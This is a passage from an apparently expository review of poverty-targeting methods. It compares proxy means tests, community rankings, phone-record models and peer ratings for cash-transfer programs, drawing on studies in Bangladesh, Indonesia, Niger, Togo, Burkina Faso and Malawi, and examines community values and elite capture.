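About 6 percent of households had no usable phone records, and the ranking put them last. Those without a phone were no poorer on average than the rest, but any poor family among them had almost no chance of being chosen.

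Aiken and colleagues trained the phone model and the proxy means test on a random three-quarters of the households and tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this 100 times with different splits. They also tested several simpler methods, including a ten-question scorecard based on a national survey from 2016–17 and an asset index. The index combines 26 possessions according to how their ownership varies together, without using consumption data. For the peer ratings, each household privately rated eight neighbors and itself on a five-step scale.

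| Method | Rank correlation with consumption | Share of poorest 21% found | Share found when each neighborhood has its own quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.65 | 52% | 43% |
| Ten-question scorecard | 0.51 | 42% | 37% |
| Asset index | 0.46 | 40% | 34% |
| Peer ratings | 0.32 | 31% | 29% |
| Phone records | 0.23 | 32% | 28% |
| Community ranking | 0.15 | 26% | 26% |
| Random draw | 0.00 | 21% | 21% |

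The community ranking found only 5 percentage points more of the poorest households than a random draw. Private peer ratings did better, but partly because they included what each household said about itself. Without those answers, their correlation with consumption dropped to 0.23, the same as for phone records. Self-ratings alone had a correlation of 0.40, but a program could hardly rely on them once people knew that a low rating brought money.

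Adding the community rankings, the phone statistics or both to the proxy traits did not make the team's model more accurate. In Indonesia, villagers' private rankings had added a little information about consumption, but the community rankings in Cox's Bazar seem to have added none.

Phone records may be more useful across a whole country, where living standards vary more than within one district. Aiken and colleagues repeated the comparison with national data from Togo, where phone records had a correlation of 0.44 with consumption, compared with 0.73 for the proxy means test. The Togo data had no community ranking and included only households with a phone number that the researchers could match to the records.

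### Did the proxy means test have a home advantage?

The test households in Bangladesh were not used to fit the formula, but they lived in the same neighborhoods as the households that were, and they answered the same survey in the same month. A government usually has to use a formula from an older survey of other places. The 52 percent is therefore close to a best case, as Aiken and colleagues acknowledge.

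Local fitting can explain part of the proxy means test's lead over the community ranking, but not most of it. The scorecard's weights came from a national survey about six years older, yet it found 42 percent of the poorest households, 10 points below the proxy means test but 16 above the community ranking. Some of the 10-point drop probably comes from asking ten questions instead of 45. The asset index, which was not fitted to consumption, found 40 percent.

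Household size could also bias the comparison. Per-capita consumption and the proxy formula both depend on it, which might explain part of their agreement. To check, the researchers recalculated consumption per "adult equivalent," which gives children less weight. The proxy's correlation with consumption fell only slightly, to 0.61, and the community ranking's rose to 0.16.

Two features of the comparison did put the neighbors' rankings at a disadvantage. The survey measured both consumption and the proxy traits in March 2023, but the community meetings took place in November. If a family's circumstances changed in those eight months, a correct ranking by its neighbors could be counted as a mistake. Neighbors also ranked households only within their own neighborhood, but the main comparison pools all 180 neighborhoods and treats the poorest tenth of each as equally poor, which they may not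 be.

In the last column of the table, the target is the poorest 21 percent within each neighborhood, which removes the second handicap. The proxy's lead over the community ranking shrinks from 26 points to 17, and the phone model's from 6 to 2. The order of the methods stays the same, but the phone model and the community ranking perform almost equally well.

The randomized experiments gave the proxy means test less of an advantage, because their formulas came from surveys one to four years older than the ones the researchers tested them on. In all three countries, though, the consumption benchmark still favored the formula, since nobody told the villagers to rank households by consumption.

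### When a less accurate method does more good

A program with a fixed budget pays for selection out of the money it could otherwise give away. Aiken and colleagues therefore asked which method would do the most good after costs. A program with budget $B$ spends $C$ on selection and divides the rest equally among $I$ recipient households, so each gets

$$b = \frac{B - C}{I}.$$

They then added up the welfare of all households, recipients or not:

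$$V = \sum_i \frac{c_i^{\,1-\sigma}}{1-\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 3,$$

where $c_i$ is household $i$'s consumption, including any transfer. The value of $\sigma$ sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With $\sigma = 3$, a small gain is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. Each method's score is the welfare gain it produces as a share of the gain from perfect selection at no cost.

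The comparison in Bangladesh assumed a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households to screen. The proxy means test would cost $177,900, leaving $229 for each recipient, while the phone model would cost $46,600, leaving $236. The extra $7 did not make up for the phone model sending more of the money to the wrong households. The proxy means test achieved 58.5 percent of the possible gain, compared with 45.1 percent for the phone model, 38.8 percent for the community ranking and 32.6 percent for a random draw.

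In Cox's Bazar, community rankings were less accurate than the short proxy interview and cost more, at $2.33 per household compared with $1.25. Interviews there were unusually cheap; the median in published studies is about $4 at ordinary exchange rates. In Indonesia, the community meeting cost less than half as much as the proxy means test.

The result reversed in Togo, where the same budget had to cover 207,000 households and the phone model was more accurate. Targeting by phone records achieved 68.1 percent of the possible gain, compared with 65.7 percent for the proxy means test. Aiken and colleagues give Togo's interview cost as $4 per household, but their total of $311,650 for the proxy means test matches a price of $1.25. At $4, each recipient under the proxy means test would get about $69 instead of $78, and the phone model would be further ahead.

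The choice between phone records and a proxy means test depends mostly on the budget per household screened, because interview costs rise with every household and the cost of running the phone model barely rises. If an interview costs $4, phone records are the better choice below about $15 per household at the accuracy found in Bangladesh, and below about $51 at the accuracy found in Togo. Of 95 countries with data on cash assistance, 66 spend more than $51 per household, so the proxy means test would be the better choice there at either level of accuracy. Ten spend less than $15, and 19 fall in between.

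Community rankings could also be the best choice for some programs if they were more accurate. In a simulation where interviews cost $4 each, they performed best for budgets of $10 to $30 per household once their correlation with consumption reached 0.50. That is more than three times the correlation for neighbors' rankings in Cox's Bazar.

These calculations assume a one-time program and leave out the time people spend being screened. Counting that time would add about 9 percent to the cost of the proxy means test. For households that send someone to the community meeting, it would nearly double the cost. A program that uses the same list for several years spreads out the cost of making it, which favors interviews and meetings over phone records. How much that helps depends on how quickly the list goes out of date.

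### Lists that age

Most accuracy tests measure consumption around the time of selection, but aid often arrives much later. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) reports a delay of about six months in Indonesia's national program and two years in a program in Cameroon. Payments may then continue for another year or two, while some recipients escape poverty and other families fall into it.

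Hillebrecht and colleagues followed households in the Nouna area of Burkina Faso, where communities had chosen the poorest 30 percent in 2007 to receive half-price health insurance. Each community elected three informants, who sorted cards separately and then settled disagreements together. The researchers simulated a proxy means test on survey data, rather than assigning methods at random, and compared the households selected by each method with the same households' consumption in 2007, 2008 and 2009. The discount was worth only about $1.20 per person per year and few families used it, so it is unlikely to have changed who was poor.

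In 2007, the proxy means test was 14 percent more accurate than the communities. Twelve months later, according to the 2020 working paper, the proxy's error rate was 12 percent higher than the communities'. After 30 months, the two differed by less than 2 percent. In the final article, *The dynamics of poverty targeting*, Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2023) found that the two methods did equally well after both 12 and 30 months. Both versions show that the proxy lost its lead within a year, but the final article does not show that the communities overtook it.

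Part of the formula's lead may come from how it was tested. The researchers fitted it to 833 households, including the 675 they used to test it, and a formula usually looks more accurate on the households it was fitted to. Some of its decline in 2008 may therefore come from testing it on a fresh survey. The communities' list wasn't fitted to those households, so this would not affect it.

The working paper also contains evidence that the communities knew long-standing facts about their neighbors. Adding the communities' choices to 26 household traits improved the researchers' predictions of who would be poor a year later by 25 percent, but did not improve their predictions of who was poor at the time. That pattern fits the Javanese farmers who knew which neighbors owned land but not who had just suffered a setback. Facts like land ownership are of little use for estimating this month's spending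 but may help predict next year's.

There is less evidence from elsewhere on how aging data affect accuracy. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy for each year its data are out of date. Phone models also become less accurate as the link between phone use and poverty changes, but an agency can update the phone data without visiting anyone. The Burkina Faso study covers one small area, and neither randomized experiment tested whether its lists stayed accurate in later years.

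### What the studies agree on

When poverty is measured by consumption at the time of selection, the proxy means test finds the poorest households more accurately than community selection does in all four countries. Aiken and colleagues list further studies with similar findings. In Malawi, Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020) compared the choices of village chiefs with a simulated formula. Sumarto and colleagues (2025) studied community selection on a large scale in Indonesia. Schnitzer and Stoeffler (2022) examined programs in five countries in and around the Sahel, but those programs differed in many ways besides the method, so comparing them isolates the method's effect less well than comparing randomly assigned villages would.

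The studies differ on how much worse villagers do than proxy scores at finding the poorest households. They use different measures, so the simplest way to compare their results is by how much each method improves on random selection.

| | Random assignment of methods | Measure | Proxy means test | Community | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Yes | Households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 44% |
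| Niger | Yes | How much less recipients consumed than non-recipients, per person per year | 30,000 francs | 4,000 francs | 0 |
| Bangladesh | No | Poorest 21% found | 52% | 26% | 21% |

The Indonesian meetings achieved nearly four-fifths of the proxy's improvement over chance. The community rankings in Bangladesh achieved about a sixth, and Niger's committees about an eighth.

The size of the community may be part of the reason. Nearly half the households in a small Indonesian neighborhood sent someone to the meeting, whereas in Niger 15 people ranked an average of about 170 households. But the countries also differ in how unequal their villages are and in what facilitators asked people to judge. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

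In Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, the community ranking and the proxy means test both found a low share of the target group, but about the share expected for a program covering 21 percent of households. Across the African programs that Aiken and colleagues compiled, the share of the target group that a method finds rises steadily with the share of households covered.

Even the more accurate method misses many poor households. In Indonesia, the proxy means test left out 52 percent of poor households. In Bangladesh, a proxy means test that used 45 traits and a formula fitted to the same district in the same month still left out 48 percent of the poorest fifth.

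## Do communities misjudge consumption, or value something else?

Suppose a village meeting ranks a widow's household among the poorest, although it consumes more than several households ranked as better off. Her neighbors may think she spends less than she does. They may know what she spends but still consider her worse off because she has nobody to fall back on. A cousin on the village council may have spoken up for her. Or the group may have been tired and ranked her carelessly. If the ranking is judged against consumption, all four cases count as the same error.

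One can write the place $m_i$ that a meeting gives household $i$ as a sum:

$$m_i = \hat c_i + v(x_i) + f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is what the neighbors believe about the household's consumption, $v(x_i)$ is an adjustment for other traits they count as part of need, $f_i$ is favoritism, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A model trained on community rankings learns only from the sum. With enough examples, the noise averages out because nothing about a household predicts it. The model still learns everything its inputs predict, including mistakes that neighbors make regularly, such as overestimating the consumption of families in large houses. It also learns favoritism if an input such as a surname reveals who has connections.

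Telling whether a community misjudges consumption or values something else requires evidence beyond its aid list. Private rankings show what people think when no leader is listening, and self-ratings show whether the households agree. If neighbors' rankings predict consumption better than visible traits do, the neighbors know something about consumption that those traits don't reveal. If two households consume the same amount but one ranks lower because of some trait, the neighbors may care about that trait or may be using it to guess at consumption. A more direct test is to have the same people rank their neighbors twice, once by consumption and once by who should get aid.

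### Agreement with neighbors and with the households themselves

Alatas and colleagues compared the lists from their Indonesian experiment with four other rankings of the same households, based on surveyed consumption, the average of the neighbors' private rankings, the neighborhood head's private ranking, and each household's rating of itself on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The table gives the average rank correlations.

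| Compared with | Proxy means test | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbors' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Self-ratings | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The meetings' rankings moved away from consumption and toward something the villagers recognized. Random mistakes can't explain this pattern, because they would have lowered the meetings' agreement with all four orderings. The hybrid's proxy check undid part of the list's shift toward the neighbors' opinion but brought it no closer to consumption.

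People from the same small neighborhood produced both the meeting's ranking and the private rankings, so they may share the same mistakes, which weakens the match between the two as evidence. The self-ratings are a better test because each household judged only itself, and the meeting's advantage was smaller on that measure. Self-ratings correlated at 0.26 with consumption, compared with 0.45 with the neighbors' rankings. Consumption may miss much of what makes people consider themselves poor. People may also rate themselves by the same visible signs that their neighbors use.

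The villagers' idea of poverty seems to be widely shared. Alatas and colleagues held half of the meetings in the daytime, when more women could come. Women represented 49 percent of households at those meetings, about 10 percentage points more than in the evening, but the daytime lists matched each of the four orderings about as well as the evening lists did. Inviting only local leaders made no clear difference either. In half of the meetings, the facilitator first asked the group to identify the ten poorest households, which raised the correlation with self-ratings by 0.06, although the evidence for the increase is weak.

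### What neighbors believe and whom they choose

Villagers' private rankings contained some information about consumption that the proxy score lacked. In a stricter test, Alatas and colleagues controlled for each trait in the formula separately. The link between neighbors' rankings and consumption shrank from 0.13 to 0.09 ranks per rank of difference but remained clearly above zero. Most of the formula's traits also affected the neighbors' rankings in the expected direction. For example, owning a car or truck raised a household by about 12 places out of 100, and owning a motorcycle by about 8.

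Alatas and colleagues infer from this that villagers had most of the formula's information and some of their own, but combined it differently. They add that households whose cards came up early in the meeting were ranked at least as accurately as under the proxy means test. They can't rule out that villagers lacked some of the formula's information. The ideal check would have been to ask people to fill in the questionnaire about their neighbors, but the team considered this too intrusive. A ranking can also contain a little private information about consumption and still be a worse guide to it than the formula.

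The experiment in Central Java comes closer to separating beliefs from values because it compared people's choices with their own beliefs. Participants ranked ten families by consumption (food spending), need and assets. They also ranked them from poorest to richest, and some of the families ranked poorest received small payments. If participants had wanted to help the families that consumed least but had misjudged which ones those were, their poorest-to-richest ranking would have followed their own consumption ranking. Instead, it matched their asset ranking almost exactly, and Trachtman reports significantly weaker matches with their consumption and need rankings. Participants knew little about consumption, and they also did not base their choices on it.

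The wording may account for some of this. In the task that decided the payments, participants ranked families from "poorest" to "richest" with no suggested criterion, and many people would call a family rich if it owns a lot. Participants might have answered differently if asked who should get the money. The Indonesian meetings used similar labels at the two ends of the string, so the same doubt applies to their lists.

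### Traits that move a household up or down the list

To see what villagers weighed besides consumption, Alatas and colleagues predicted each household's place in the villagers' ranking from its surveyed consumption and many other traits. Each estimate in the table compares households that consume the same amount per person but differ in one trait. Ranks run from 0 for the poorest place in the village to 100 for the richest, so a negative number means that villagers ranked households with that trait as poorer than their consumption implies. Parentheses mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

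| Difference between households | Neighbors' private rankings | Community lists | Proxy lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption per person | +12 | +14 | +9 |
| Widow as head | −10 | −11 | (+1) |
| Twice as many members | +11 | +11 | (−2) |
| Serious illness | −4 | (−2) | (+1) |
| Head with primary schooling or less | −3 | (−1) | −11 |
| Leader in the household or family | +9 | +5 | +6 |
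| All savings in a bank, compared with none | +10 | +10 | +12 |
| Ethnic minority | (−2) | −5 | (+1) |

Alatas and colleagues suggest that villagers look beyond current spending to how well a family could cope with trouble. A household with prominent relatives or money in the bank can get through a bad harvest, so it needs help less than its consumption suggests. A widow or a sick person is less able to earn.

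The last column complicates this account because the proxy lists, like the community lists, rank households with bank savings or prominent relatives higher than their measured consumption would. The proxy formula predicts only consumption, so this pattern should not reflect a local idea of need. It probably arises because a single survey measures a family's usual consumption with error. Savings and connections are signs of long-term prosperity, so they capture some of what the survey missed. Community lists would show the same pattern even if villagers cared only about consumption.

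Villagers ranked households that spent more on tobacco and alcohol lower than others with the same total consumption. Alatas and colleagues suggest that villagers treat smoking and drinking as a problem for the whole family rather than as behavior to punish. But the proxy lists show a shift of the same size, even though the formula does not use tobacco spending.

Widowhood, household size and ethnic minority status pass this check because they shift the community lists but not the proxy lists. Illness passes it only in the private rankings. By these estimates, a widow's household could consume about 1.7 times as much per person as another household and still get the same place on the community list.

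Alatas and colleagues offer two explanations for why traits linked to earning power affect villagers' rankings. Villagers may deliberately rank people by what they could earn, so that an educated person with a low income, who could do better, has less claim to help than a widow whose low income is not her choice. Or they may use schooling as a clue to consumption because it is easier to see. Alatas and colleagues object to the second explanation because villagers would have to give schooling too much weight for it to matter once consumption is held constant. This objection is weaker because the survey measures consumption imperfectly, so even a sensible use of the clue could produce the small effect in the private rankings.

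Larger programs show the same preference for widows. *Community Targeting at Scale*, by Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, examined two in Indonesia. One was an experiment with a conditional cash transfer worth almost $1,000 over six years. The other was a pandemic program in which village governments chose about 8 million households. Among households with the same consumption, communities favored widows in both programs, as they had in the original experiment. They also favored people who had recently been ill. The recipients they chose consumed about 10 percent more than a proxy means test's recipients in the first program and about 13 percent more in the second, where the proxy means test was simulated on fresh data.

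In the cash transfer experiment, neighbors had privately ranked the recipients chosen by the community as worse off than those chosen by the proxy. Sumarto and colleagues conclude that communities made "an affirmative decision to target local perceptions of poverty." The private rankings have the same weakness as those in the original experiment. The villages also started with a list of households selected by a proxy means test, enough to fill about three-quarters of their places, so the final list partly reflected the formula.

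Communities were more likely to select households with a larger share of children for the cash transfer, which was meant for families with children, but less likely to select them for the pandemic program. Villagers seem to have adjusted their criteria to the purpose of the aid. A model trained on the lists from one program could therefore use the wrong weights for another.

### Dividing by head count

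Per-capita consumption treats a family of five as needing two and a half times as much as a couple. That is probably too much, because people who live together share a roof, a stove and a lamp. Economists call these savings economies of scale, and they adjust for them with an equivalence scale, which puts households of different sizes on a common footing. A standard version divides total consumption $Y$ by an effective number of members:

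$$\tilde y = \frac{Y}{\left(n-(1-\alpha)k\right)^{\theta}}$$

The household has $n$ members, of whom $k$ are children, and each child costs $\alpha$ times as much as an adult. The exponent $\theta$ is lower when members can save more by sharing. At $\theta = 1$ sharing saves nothing, and if children also cost as much as adults, the result is per-capita consumption. At $\theta = 0$ extra members cost nothing, so the result is the household's total consumption.

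A family of five that consumes 2 million rupiah a month is poorer per person than a couple that consumes 1 million (400,000 compared with 500,000, counting children as adults for simplicity). But if $\theta$ is below about 0.76, the couple ranks as poorer. Two villages with perfect knowledge of both households could therefore rank them differently because they disagree about how much people save by living together.

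Olken (2003, *Revealed Community Equivalence Scales*) worked out which equivalence scale Indonesian villages were using from how they shared out aid. After the economic crisis of 1997–98, the government sent villages monthly allotments of subsidized rice, and village heads had wide freedom to choose who received it. Olken used a 1999 national survey to estimate how a household's total spending, size and share of children affected its chance of getting rice compared with other households in the same village. The scale comes from how much more a household with an extra member could spend and still have the same chance of getting rice.

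The estimates were $\theta = 0.85$ and $\alpha = 0.93$. Villages acted as if a third adult needed 84 percent as much as each of the first two, and a child 76 percent. Economists usually estimate a child's needs from what families buy, and they get only 40 to 50 percent. The villages' rule was about halfway between those estimates and a head count. It was closer to a head count in poorer villages, where food probably takes more of the budget and families have less to share.

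The same method can be applied to other traits. A household headed by a widow could spend 51 percent more than one that was not and have the same chance of getting rice. The figure was also 51 percent if the head had been sick for the whole previous month, 20 percent if there had been a recent layoff, and 19 percent if the head could not read. Olken acknowledges that villages may have measured spending badly and used these traits as substitutes for it.

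Olken's model multiplies the benefit a village thinks a household gets from aid by a welfare weight, which is how much the village values that benefit. A village might favor a sick man because it thinks money does more for him, or because it wants to insure everyone against illness. Even with perfect measurement, the village's list would not show which reason applied, because it reflects only the product of the benefit and the weight. Olken also notes that the aid was rice, so villages may have looked for households that were short of food.

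The lists from the later experiment also treat large households as better off, but to a much greater degree. If a household's place depends on $b\log(Y/n) + g\log n$, the implied scale is

$$\theta = 1 - \frac{g}{b}.$$

For the community lists, $b$ is 0.197 and $g$ is 0.154, which gives a $\theta$ of about 0.22. The method is rough, since it gives about 1.2 for the proxy lists, where $\theta$ should be close to 1. But an error of that size would not account for the difference between 0.22 and 0.85. The village heads who gave out rice would have ranked the family of five ahead of the couple, while the meetings would have ranked the couple first.

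One possible explanation is that the two tasks led people to consider different things. When neighbors at a meeting decide which of two households is better off, they may picture a family's land, motorcycle and two wages without dividing by the number of people who depend on them. That would be a mistake about living standards rather than a considered view about sharing. Those handing out rice are more likely to think about how many people it has to feed.

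Household size probably explains a good part of the gap in the Indonesian experiment, because doubling the number of members moved a household almost as far up the community list as doubling its consumption per person. It explains little in Bangladesh, where the community ranking's correlation with the consumption benchmark barely rose when Aiken and colleagues gave children less weight in the benchmark.

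Besides its treatment of head count, the benchmark is questionable because a family with medical bills may gain more from an extra dollar than a healthy family with the same consumption. In *Assessing Targeting Performance*, Trachtman and Ligon judged a Ghanaian cash program by the marginal utility of spending, meaning how much a little more spending is worth to a household. They found that community selection may be more accurate than proxy-based methods by that standard. In Java, however, participants' rankings of who most needed extra money agreed poorly with an index that the researchers there built on the same idea.

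### Ethnic and religious minorities

A community's own criteria could include prejudice, but there was little sign of it in the Indonesian meetings. Villagers ranked ethnic minorities about 5 places out of 100 poorer than others with the same consumption, which made them more likely to receive the money. Alatas and colleagues suggest that villagers may have taken extra care to preserve social harmony. Religious minorities were ranked about the same as everyone else. In the two larger programs, Sumarto and colleagues found no significant discrimination against people from other provinces or districts.

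The rice program had a much worse result. Olken counted a household as a religious minority if its village had places of worship but none of the household's own religion. Such a household had the same chance of getting rice as an otherwise similar one only if it spent 40 percent less. The studies differ in their definitions, their years and who chose the recipients. Village heads controlled the rice, whereas outside facilitators ran the meetings and read each ranking aloud. A model trained on the rice lists could learn to penalize religious minorities even without data on religion, if other inputs such as location revealed it.

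Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the meetings in Bangladesh excluded minorities, but their sample was too small to settle the question. The estimated difference was about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

### Weaker signs of a local concept in Niger and Bangladesh

In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer found that the proxy means test and the committees both matched villagers' perceptions of who was poor well. If communities everywhere applied their own idea of poverty, the committees should have matched those perceptions better than the formula did. The two methods may have performed similarly because the committees judged by visible wealth, including many of the possessions that a proxy questionnaire records. The committees' recipients owned less livestock and fewer assets than their neighbors but consumed almost as much.

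In Bangladesh, the community ranking was only slightly closer to households' ratings of their own wealth than to their consumption. The proxy means test matched those self-ratings better than the community meeting did, the reverse of the Indonesian result. Aiken and colleagues conclude that a broader idea of welfare does not explain why the meetings did so poorly in Bangladesh.

Communities in Bangladesh favored some of the same kinds of people as those in Indonesia. Households with a widowed head were about 12 percentage points more likely to make the community's list than otherwise similar households with the same consumption. But Indonesian communities also favored households that spent a larger share of their budget on food, and those in Bangladesh did not. A few shared preferences can't explain why the list in Bangladesh was nearly unrelated to consumption.

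Private ratings tracked consumption better than the rankings from community meetings did. Aiken and colleagues think this could be because meetings lose some of what individuals know, or because participants give weight to things other than consumption. The difference also partly reflects how the researchers asked the question. The private ratings used a fixed scale from having the least to having the most, so they could capture differences between neighborhoods, while each meeting only ranked households within one neighborhood. When respondents privately ranked the same neighbors against one another, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.03 with consumption, compared with 0.15 for the meetings' rankings, so it is not clear that discussion made the judgments worse.

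Ignorance seems to be a larger part of the problem. Using only the ratings in which respondents were confident raised the correlation with consumption from 0.23 to 0.32. If neighbors had known what each household consumed but deliberately ranked by something else, there would be little reason to expect their confident ratings to be closer to consumption. Well-known households may be easier to judge for other reasons, but the pattern suggests that many of the less confident ratings were guesses.

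## Do local leaders steer benefits to themselves?

A community's list can also go wrong through elite capture, in which local leaders steer benefits to themselves, their relatives or their allies. Many governments prefer a formula partly because they fear this, even where villagers know more about one another than any questionnaire reveals.

### Why economists expect capture

*Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) starts from a trade-off described by Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee. Running an aid program from the capital limits capture by local elites, but it gives up local leaders' better information and their advantage in monitoring. For example, a village head who knows which families are struggling can also add a relative to the list of recipients.

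A simple inequality captures the temptation. A leader gains by adding an undeserving household when

$$B > pK,$$

where $B$ is the value of the benefit, $p$ is the chance that others notice, and $K$ is what the leader loses if they do, such as office or the neighbors' respect. Capture should therefore be worse when benefits are large and decisions are private. It should also be worse when a leader's family could pass for poor, because then nobody can be sure that anything is wrong.

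Earlier studies had found elite capture in some programs but not in others. In India, Bardhan and Mookherjee found little of it in the allocation of credit and farming kits, while Besley, Pande and Rao found that elected officials were more likely than others to benefit from a transfer program.

### Telling capture from honest choices

The village head's brother may be on the list because he is poor. To find capture, researchers compare leaders' households with others that are equally badly off, using a regression such as

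$$\Pr(\text{household } i \text{ benefits}) = a + \beta E_i + \gamma \log c_i,$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if the household includes a leader or a leader's relative and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its consumption per person. The coefficient $\beta$ is the advantage that comes with being connected. Without the consumption term, capture could stay hidden. Leaders' families are usually somewhat better off, so they could take more places than they should and still receive aid less often than other households.

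The adjustment is imperfect because a single survey misses some of a family's long-term wealth. If leaders' families are richer than their survey answers suggest, a list made without favoritism would include fewer of them than the equation predicts, so there could be some capture even when $\beta$ is zero. Comparing $\beta$ between villages that used a formula and villages that chose recipients themselves removes much of this problem, because the survey errors are the same in both. The most convincing test is to randomize who controls the list.

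### Closed meetings in Indonesia

Alatas and colleagues tested this in their first Indonesian experiment, the one with the $3 payment. In a random half of the community and hybrid villages, facilitators encouraged everyone to attend the ranking meeting. In the other half, only people invited by the subvillage head could attend, up to a maximum of seven. The head had to invite at least one woman and was under some pressure to include people who usually take part in village decisions, such as teachers and religious leaders. In a later survey, 48 percent of households in the open-meeting villages said they had attended, compared with 18 percent in the closed-meeting villages.

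Closing the meeting changed the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points, plus or minus about 3. This result alone does not rule out capture, because leaders might have dominated the open meetings too. Facilitators reported that a few people dominated the conversation in only 15 percent of meetings, but the comparison with proxy villages is better evidence.

In the proxy villages, households tied to elites were 6.3 percentage points less likely than others to be on the beneficiary list, as expected of better-off families. In villages with open community meetings, the gap was 6.7 to 7.8 points wider, depending on the specification. Alatas and colleagues write "percent" for these figures, but the coefficients are percentage points. They amount to about a quarter of an average household's chance of being listed. Part of the wider gap comes from other households gaining places, and the estimates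 imply that elite-tied households' own chance of being listed fell by about 2.5 points.

Alatas and colleagues describe this as a penalty on elites. That may be too strong, because when they held consumption and many other traits constant, community lists ranked leaders' families as no wealthier than proxy lists did. Villagers may have been responding to other traits, such as family size. Neither explanation fits well with elite capture.

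Leaders may have favored themselves slightly more in private. In the closed meetings, the extra gap shrank to 2.6 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The difference between open and closed meetings was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise enough that closing the meetings could have helped elite households by as much as 10 points. The experiment shows that leaders did not do clearly better than under a formula, but it does not settle how much the audience restrained them.

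### Raising the stakes

Because few people would risk their reputation for $3, the 2013 study repeated the test in 400 other villages with the conditional cash transfer, which paid an average of $150 a year for up to six years, or about 300 times as much in total. Half of the villages, chosen at random, used the government's usual proxy procedure. The rest held meetings, and in a random half of those villages the hamlet head invited only five to eight leaders. No government official checked the meetings' decisions afterward.

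The team also measured elite status more carefully. Interviewers asked each respondent to name the hamlet's leaders and their relatives, and a household counted as elite if at least two respondents named it. The survey separated formal leaders, who hold government positions such as village secretary, from informal ones, such as teachers and religious leaders. The researchers checked this method against 1,658 households that formal leaders had named as their own family, and 79 percent of these were also named by at least two other respondents.

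Leaders took no extra places even when much more money was available. The households of formal leaders and their relatives were 2 percentage points less likely to receive the transfer than others with the same consumption after open meetings, and 6 points less likely after closed meetings. The difference could easily be chance, but capture would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

Leaders could have rewarded friends or supporters instead of relatives. Alatas and colleagues checked for this by comparing 23 characteristics of the households chosen in open and closed meetings, and found no systematic difference. People who shared more social groups with the hamlet head were also no more likely to benefit.

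### Capture after the list is finished

There was more evidence of favoritism in Indonesia's existing programs. Formal leaders and their relatives were 5 percentage points more likely than other households with the same consumption to receive a 2008 cash transfer, 8 points more likely to have subsidized health insurance and 3 points more likely to get subsidized rice. Informal leaders and their relatives were 6 to 7 points less likely to benefit from each program. Control over these programs was not randomized, so the figures show only that holding formal office was correlated with receiving extra benefits.

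Formal leaders' advantage seems to have arisen late in the process. They had no advantage when the researchers used the government's official 2008 targeting data to work out who should have received aid. The advantage appeared only in households' reports of what they had received, so someone had probably changed the lists during distribution. For health insurance and rice, the advantage was, if anything, larger in villages that elected their heads than in those with appointed ones.

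Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, the published version of the study, estimate what this cost the poor. Formal leaders and their relatives made up about 15 percent of the population and consumed 9 percent more than other people. In the worst case, health insurance, their advantage was 8 points in a program that covered 42 percent of households. Capture therefore raised the average consumption of the people who benefited by roughly

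$$0.15 \times \frac{0.08}{0.42} \times 0.09 \approx 0.003,$$

or three-tenths of a percent.

The team also calculated each program's share of the welfare gain from perfect selection, the same kind of score Aiken and colleagues used in Bangladesh. Removing formal leaders' advantage would have raised the health insurance program's score from 61.8 to 62.9 percent. The average improvement across four programs would have been about half a percentage point. Choosing recipients strictly by proxy scores from a careful survey would have added between 7 and 17 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the benefit of proxy scores, because the household traits came from the same survey as the consumption benchmark, but the difference is large enough that it would remain after a sizable correction.

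The loss is small mainly because local leaders in Indonesia are few and not much richer than their neighbors. If their families had consumed twice as much as other people, the same advantage would have raised beneficiaries' average consumption by nearly 3 percent. The calculation also leaves out theft of money or rice before it reaches households.

### Committees that favored their own members

Niger's program gave each village three committees, so Premand and Schnitzer could check how each committee treated its own members. They compared members' households with others that neighbors considered similarly poor and that had similar consumption, food security, assets, livestock and food stocks.

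| Ranking | Members' extra chance of selection | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Women's committee | 2.8 points | None |
| Leaders' committee | 14.0 points | Clear |
| Mixed committee of non-leaders | 20.4 points | Clear |
| Average of all three | 8.2 points | Weak |

The largest advantage was in a committee with no leaders on it. Taking part in the ranking seems to have mattered, regardless of a person's status in the village. Members' relatives had no detectable advantage.

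Averaging helped because a household could influence only one of the three rankings. If the other two committees had treated members like anyone else, averaging should have cut the typical advantage to about a third, or roughly 4 points. The estimate of 8.2 points is twice that, which might mean that committees also favored each other's members, but it is too imprecise to tell. With 15 members, an 8.2-point advantage amounts to about one extra place out of the 73 or so in an average village. Excluding members from the analysis did not significantly change the committees' inclusion errors.

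The researchers randomly assigned villages to selection methods, but they did not randomly choose the committee members. Village assemblies picked people they trusted, who may have differed from their neighbors in ways the survey missed. An honest member might also rank their own family as poorer than outsiders would, because people know about their own debts and illnesses but often not about other people's. The women's committee showed little sign of this, but the estimate had a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

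### Chiefs in Malawi

Traditional chiefs in southern Malawi seem to have nearly ideal conditions for steering aid to themselves. They usually inherit their position, and the government gives them no strict rule for deciding who is poor and does not check their choices. *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) examines how chiefs allocated two kinds of aid among 1,559 households in 61 villages. One was a voucher that covered about 98 percent of the price of fertilizer and seed. The other was a package of food worth about $72, which the government introduced after a drought and a currency devaluation in 2012.

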